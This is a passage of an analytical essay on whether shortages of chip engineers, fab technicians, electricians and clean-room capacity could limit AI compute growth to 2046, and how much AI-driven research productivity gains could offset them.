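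Better algorithms can still affect the ten doublings through demand. If cheaper answers lead customers to ask for many more, AI companies earn more and can buy more hardware. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, even as the cost of a given answer fell about 13-fold a year.

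## Whether there are enough engineers, builders and laboratories

Engineers would have to develop the stacked transistors, cheaper packaging and better memory on which further progress depends, and technicians and electricians would have to build and run the factories and data centres. A shortage of researchers would slow the improvement in price-performance, while a shortage of technicians or electricians would delay projects that companies had already decided to fund. Those delays would matter less over twenty years than over two.

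### The chip workforce by region

The SEMI Foundation, the training arm of the equipment makers' association, expects the chip industry to need 2.6 million workers worldwide by 2030. Its regional figures are rough, since they add up to only 2.2 million. They appear to be total workforces rather than new hires, because the 450,000 for the Americas is close to another forecast for the United States alone. The table shows five of these regional figures beside the fall in births, because most people who will finish a first degree in 2046 are now about two years old.

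| Region | Chip workers needed by 2030 | Fall in births, 2004 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 700,000 | 40% |
| Americas | 450,000 | 12% (United States) |
| Europe | 271,000 | about 20% (European Union) |
| Taiwan | 146,000 | 38% |
| South Korea | 104,000 | 50% |

In most countries, the chip industry employs too small a share of workers for this decline to matter much, but Taiwan is an exception. If a career in chips lasts thirty years, Taiwan has to recruit nearly 5,000 people a year to maintain a workforce of 146,000. That is equal to 3–4% of the number of people born there in 2024.

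Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry faces critical talent crisis* reports that SEMI also expects chip companies to need about one million more skilled workers by 2030, and to be short of more than 100,000 engineers in Europe and more than 200,000 in Asia and the Pacific. In 2022 the South Korean government, which defines the chip workforce much more broadly than SEMI does, expected the country's to grow from 177,000 to 304,000 by 2031, or 5.6% a year. Chinese industry bodies forecast a shortage of about 230,000 people by 2024. In Taiwan, a job site counted more than 30,000 unfilled chip jobs a month in 2022 but only about 23,000 in 2023, after demand for electronics weakened.

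### Researchers and chip designers

The best-known American forecast is *Chipping Away* (2023), which the Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned from the consultancy Oxford Economics. It put the American chip industry's workforce at 345,000 at the start of 2023, including 109,000 people who designed chips or wrote the software that designers use. It projected that the workforce would grow 4.2% a year to reach 460,000 by 2030. At current graduation rates, about 67,000 of the new jobs would go unfilled: 27,300 for engineers, 13,400 for computer scientists and 26,400 for technicians.

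Engineers with a master's degree or doctorate made up about 17,000 of that gap. The same study estimated that 16,000 foreign engineers with these degrees leave the United States every year, so persuading a single year's group to stay would almost close this part of the gap for the whole decade. It would help much less to sustain ten doublings worldwide, because many of those engineers presumably work in the industry elsewhere after they leave.

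A 2026 forecast by McKinsey, the SEMI Foundation and the National Network for Microelectronics Education, a training network, is much higher. Quinn's *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge* reports that American chip companies will need 189,000 more workers between 2026 and 2030, made up of 104,000 engineers, 73,000 technicians and 12,000 computer scientists. The expected supply is only 62,000. SEMI puts the shortfall at 127,000 to 157,000.

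American universities produce about 132,000 graduates a year in engineering fields relevant to chips, according to SIA and Oxford Economics. Chip companies would have to hire about 16% of these graduates each year to find 104,000 engineers in five years. Quinn reports that only about 3% of engineering graduates now enter the industry, and that 73% of employers have significant difficulty filling engineering jobs. Companies would therefore have to recruit experienced engineers from other industries as well as graduates.

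Those engineers would need extra training before they were useful. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026) cites a government survey in which companies said this takes one to two years for engineers new to chips. New researchers take far longer to train. Someone who starts university in 2026 and goes on to a doctorate would begin contributing around 2037, when five of the ten generations should already be complete.

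Companies can also raise research effort without hiring in proportion. LaRocca (2026), in *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*, reports that American chip companies spent a record $76.8 billion on research in 2025. Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing spending by a graduate's average wage. If that wage was about $128,000, the spending was equivalent to 600,000 researchers, more than five times the number of designers in the American industry two years earlier. The spending also covers process engineers, staff abroad, higher salaries, software, test chips and machines. Part of the required fourfold rise in research effort could therefore come from better equipment for the same people, though at some point they would have no time to use more of it.

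### Fab technicians

Technicians install, calibrate and repair the machines in a fab. Karsten and Koslosky report that technicians hold nearly half of all foundry jobs, and that 82% of these technician jobs required no more than a high school diploma in 2022. If technicians also made up nearly half of the 206,000 people who made chips in the United States in 2023, there were about 100,000 of them.

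Training technicians is quick, with American courses ranging from ten-day boot camps to two-year degrees. More than 900 people have completed a forty-hour course that Intel and TSMC helped set up in Arizona, but many of the graduates surveyed were still looking for work because employers had slowed their hiring. Industry representatives told Karsten and Koslosky that they worried less about technicians than about people with advanced degrees.

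Fabs also employ few people for their cost. In 2024 TSMC expected its three Arizona fabs, costing $65 billion, to employ about 6,000 people, or one for every $11 million invested. SEMI expects chipmakers worldwide to spend $166 billion on equipment this year. That would pay for about eight leading fabs at $20 billion each, which would need around 17,000 workers at 2,000 per fab, less than 1% of the industry's workforce. The true number is higher because older types of fab need more workers per dollar, but SEMI's figure of one million is hard to reach without counting replacements for people who leave and many jobs outside fabs.

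### Electricians and builders

None of these forecasts covers the people who build the fabs. Karsten and Koslosky report that projects in Arizona and Ohio ran late and cost more because they lacked skilled tradespeople, particularly electricians and pipefitters who had worked on clean rooms, the nearly dust-free halls where fabs make chips. Places that build fabs continually seem to build them faster. In the 2010s, building a fab took about nine months less in Taiwan than in the United States, and eight months less in China, although permits and regulations account for some of the difference.

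Data centres compete for the same electricians. The United States has about 820,000 of them, and the government expects that number to grow 9% between 2024 and 2034. An apprenticeship takes four or five years.

By a rough calculation, about 230,000 people worldwide are working on the construction of AI data centres at any one time. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, $1 trillion a year pays for about 23 gigawatts of data centres. The 1.2-gigawatt site at Abilene had roughly 6,000 workers at its busiest, or 5,000 per gigawatt, and the calculation assumes that a site takes two years to build. The United States hosts 58% of AI investment, so its share would be about 130,000, less than 2% of its construction workers.

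There is therefore no general shortage of builders, but local shortages can easily occur. Many data centres are going up in places with few electricians, so workers have to move there or commute long distances. Karsten and Koslosky also warn that the specialised crews will disperse after the current wave of fab construction and would have to be assembled and trained again for the next one.

### Whether earlier forecasts came true

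The American forecasts are old enough for a partial test. An earlier Oxford Economics study, published by the SIA in 2021 and summarised in I-Connect007's *SIA, Oxford Economics Analyze Semiconductor Workforce in the United States*, predicted that a $50 billion federal programme would create an average of 185,000 temporary jobs a year between 2021 and 2026. Congress passed such a programme, the CHIPS Act, in August 2022. *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2026) compares counties with chip companies to similar counties with other high-tech industries. It estimates that the Act created about 15,000 to 16,000 jobs in the chip industry and 15,000 to 30,000 in related industries.

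McKinsey's *Reimagining labor to close the expanding US semiconductor talent gap* gave another forecast in 2024. The table compares all four forecasts.

| Forecast | Who commissioned or produced it | What it predicted | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | SIA, from Oxford Economics | 185,000 temporary jobs a year, 2021–2026 | About 30,000 to 46,000 jobs |
| 2023 | SIA, from Oxford Economics | Growth from 345,000 to 460,000 jobs by 2030 | Chip and component jobs fell 8% in three years |
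| 2024 | McKinsey | A shortage of 59,000 to 146,000 engineers and technicians by 2029 | Too early to say |
| 2026 | McKinsey, SEMI Foundation and the training network | A shortage of 127,000 to 157,000 workers by 2030 | Too early to say |

The comparison in the first row is a little unfair, because the 2021 study probably also counted jobs that depend on spending by chip and construction workers. The second miss is clearer. Employment had been rising just before it, by 4.3% a year since 2021 according to the White House's *U.S. Semiconductor Jobs Are Making a Comeback* (2024), which is close to the rate assumed in the SIA study.

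The trend then reversed. *The State of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce (2026 Benchmark Report)* (2026), by the staffing company AMTEC, reports that employment in chips and other electronic components fell from a peak of about 401,000 in 2023 to 368,400 in March 2026. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Semiconductor and Other Electronic Component Manufacturing* (2026) shows it still falling slowly over the winter. This category excludes chip designers, whom the SIA's total includes, but it covers the factory jobs that the forecasts expected to grow fastest.

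Chip companies' hiring depends on how their business is doing as well as on the supply of workers. Intel cut more than 20,000 jobs worldwide in 2025 because its business was doing badly. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* finds that customer demand appeared to influence the timetables of some subsidised fabs. A forecast that adds up the jobs at every announced fab will be too high if companies postpone some of those fabs.

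The forecasters also had something to gain from large numbers. The SIA study recommended making it easier for foreign graduates to stay, which the SIA's members want. Eastland and Smillie, in *Chip worker shortfall endangers US factory revival*, report that the 2026 study recommended continued government money for training programmes, and one of its producers runs such programmes. Official forecasts of new jobs by 2032 vary. Karsten and Koslosky list 70,000 from the federal Bureau of Industry and Security and 120,000 from the National Semiconductor Economic Roadmap.

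Engineers are still hard to hire. In 2022, 5% of companies' engineering jobs went unfilled, and chip manufacturers were short of about 13,000 workers, roughly a tenth of the shortage now forecast for 2030.

### How a shortage corrects itself

Chip companies can afford to pay workers much more. Suppose a fab worker costs $150,000 a year and the $11 million of plant needed for each job lasts five years. Doubling the worker's pay would raise the combined cost of labour and plant by about 6%. On a gigawatt data centre, 5,000 builders paid $120,000 a year for two years would cost $1.2 billion, less than 3% of the $44 billion total. Doubling electricians' pay is easily worthwhile if it prevents a delay that would leave expensive chips idle.

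There is little sign so far that chipmakers have had to raise wages. NBER's *Job Growth in Counties Targeted by the CHIPS and Science Act*, a summary of the study by Erten and colleagues, reports no evidence that the Act raised wages in the chip industry. But Brookings' *Employment impacts of the CHIPS Act*, describing the same study, notes that employment and wages began rising a year before the Act became law. If a shortage of workers had been the main constraint, wages would probably have risen more clearly.

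Higher pay fills jobs fastest when workers already have the skills. Quinn reports that Arizona could close its projected labour gaps by attracting about 5% of the engineers and 2% of the technicians in related industries such as aerospace and electronics. This would take a year or two, mostly for retraining. Encouraging more students to choose engineering takes at least four years to add workers, and the boom that attracted them may be over by then.

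The industry has made this problem worse by hiring in booms and laying people off in slumps. McKinsey's *New tactics for new talent* finds that American job advertisements for chip engineers and technicians tripled between 2020 and 2022, to 25,000. Total employment began to fall in 2023. Karsten and Koslosky say this history makes it hard to keep workers, who can find steadier jobs elsewhere in technology.

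Immigration could work faster than training, since a government can change its visa rules in months. But American chip companies were asking Congress to admit more skilled workers as early as 1999 and still are. Canada, Britain and Singapore have been making their visas easier to get. Immigration can relieve a shortage in one country, but it increases the world's supply of researchers only if it gives people chances to do research that they would not have had at home.

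### Clean rooms and pilot lines

Researchers also need somewhere to make what they design. A new type of transistor has to work on the same large wafers and machines that a commercial fab uses, and no university can afford all the machines. Companies therefore share pilot lines, which are small fabs that make experimental chips. The best known is at imec, a research centre in Leuven, Belgium, which is building a €2.5 billion line for processes beyond the 2-nanometre generation. More than half of the money is public. In 2023, New York State and several companies announced a $10 billion research complex in Albany with a new clean room of about 50,000 square feet. Arizona State University has a clean room of the same size, according to Quinn.

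The newest lithography machines are the hardest equipment to get. ASML's latest extreme-ultraviolet model, which prints finer lines than earlier ones, costs around €350 million. Intel received the first at the end of 2023 and did not plan to use the technology for large-scale production until about 2027. ASML usually takes more than a year to deliver a machine.

These sums are large for a university but not for the industry. The imec line costs about 4% of what American chip companies spend on research in a year. If research effort has to quadruple, chipmakers and governments could pay for several more lines like it without much strain.

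An advanced wafer goes through hundreds of steps and spends three or four months in the fab, so researchers who wait for the result of one experiment before planning the next get only three or four attempts a year. Spending on more clean rooms lets them run more experiments at once, but each still takes as long. Companies would struggle to take risks on radical ideas if every attempt cost $100 million or took two years, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors*. It suggests letting researchers add small experimental circuits to an existing chip, so that the cost depends on the size of the change.

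### The gain that AI would have to provide

If research productivity keeps falling at its historical rate, a constant number of researchers would each have to achieve about 7% more every year to keep computing power doubling every two years. By 2046, each would have to achieve about four times as much as today. If the research workforce keeps growing by 3.3% a year, the required yearly gain per researcher falls from 7% to 3.8%. Estimates of the total increase in research effort needed range from two to eight times, which would require a constant workforce to achieve between 3.5% and 11% more each year.

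An early improvement helps more than a late one because it speeds up every later generation. The table shows the single jump in output per researcher that would allow ten doublings by 2046 in Jones's model, assuming no other gains.

| Research workforce | Jump needed now | Jump needed in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.2 times | 3.3 times |
| Grows 3.3% a year | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |

Scientists already report smaller gains than these. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 45-hour week, that leaves time for about 18% more work, enough to meet the required 7% a year for two and a half years. The scientists estimated the saving themselves, and several of the researchers who ran the survey work for Google, which sells AI.

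More work does not necessarily mean more discoveries. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI has helped less in the laboratory. Codreanu told Gamble (2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*) that tasks AI may not yet do well still hold back discovery.

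Records of how scientists use AI are consistent with this. *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for example to check or correct the answer.

### Evidence from AI research

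The largest measured gains come from AI companies' own research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic for eleven weeks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's evidence, which included results from unreleased models, figures on staff and computing power, and interviews with about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

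A doubling would be almost enough for chip research too, if it happened there. But METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. It also measures how fast the models improve, not how much each researcher achieves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

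The acceleration of AI research may continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. If that happened, a forecast based on the number of human researchers would be useless. Even then, AI would need fabs to make better chips, and at first it would have to use existing ones.

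Coding is the part of AI research that has sped up most visibly. Thomas Kwa of METR calculates that if researchers spend half their time on other work that coding cannot replace, even instant coding could at most double their output, though not all of his colleagues agree.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests one kind of work beyond coding, the choice of experiments. AI models and 24 human experts worked on the same set of eight problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each participant had 40 hours of computing time on one H100. Participants decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, while another AI model wrote all the code. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the models were compared with the best expert result.

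Claude Opus 5.5 reached the experts' scores with 2.3 times less computing time (margin of error 1.15 to 4.4 times), and cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months, and that pace has not quickened.

This is encouraging for chip research because good judgement reduces the number of experiments needed, and clean rooms cannot run experiments quickly. If AI could choose wafer experiments 2.3 times as well as people, a pilot line would produce as much knowledge in one year as it now does in more than two. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results. A model could try many ideas in 40 hours, whereas a chip process gives it a few results a year, and machine faults make many of those hard to interpret.

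### What software can speed up in chip research

Companies have used AI in chip design for several years. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in 2022 that moving Nvidia's library of basic circuits to a new manufacturing process had taken about ten people most of a year. He said an AI tool could do 92% of the library in a few days on a few graphics chips. That saves a lot of labour, but moving the library is a small part of designing a processor.

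Chip factories are also using AI. The *Semiconductor Talent Transformation Study* (2026), by Deloitte and the Global Semiconductor Alliance, an industry body, describes a tool that has reduced machine downtime at Intel by helping engineers find the cause of faults. ASML is working on AI that adjusts its lithography machines while they run. In the study's survey, 32% of industry leaders named more innovation as a key result of using AI, but neither the survey nor these examples measure how much more a chip researcher achieves with it.

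The effect on total output depends on how much of the work software can speed up. If AI makes a share *d* of the work *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the total gain is

1 / (1 − *d* + *d*/*s*)

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 75% | 1.6 times | 3.1 times | 4 times |
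| 90% | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |

With a growing workforce, AI could provide the 1.5-fold increase by making about 40% of the work ten times faster. That seems achievable, given what AI already does in software research. With a constant workforce, AI would have to make 60% of the work ten times faster.

The share probably differs greatly between companies. It could be very high at Nvidia, where engineers do most of their work on computers, and could be less than half at TSMC or a toolmaker, where they learn mainly from wafers and machines. Progress in design alone would not be enough for long, because chipmakers also have to learn to manufacture stacked transistors.

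Better design tools could also save some laboratory time. In a 2024 industry survey, only 14% of chip projects worked the first time, and a serious mistake can add three or four months in the fab. AI that found more mistakes before manufacturing would shorten these projects even if the fab ran no faster. Simulation could replace some experiments on materials, but researchers need measurements from real wafers to check the simulations.

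AI would help construction the least, because it can plan a site and order the parts, but people still have to pull cables and weld pipes unless robots become much more capable. How many builders ten doublings would need depends mostly on how quickly researchers make chips more energy-efficient, because that determines how many gigawatts of data centres companies must add. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, the United States would need only about 160,000 people building AI data centres in 2046, compared with 130,000 now. At 30% a year it would need about 700,000, and at 20% about 3.5 million, or more than 40% of its present construction workforce.
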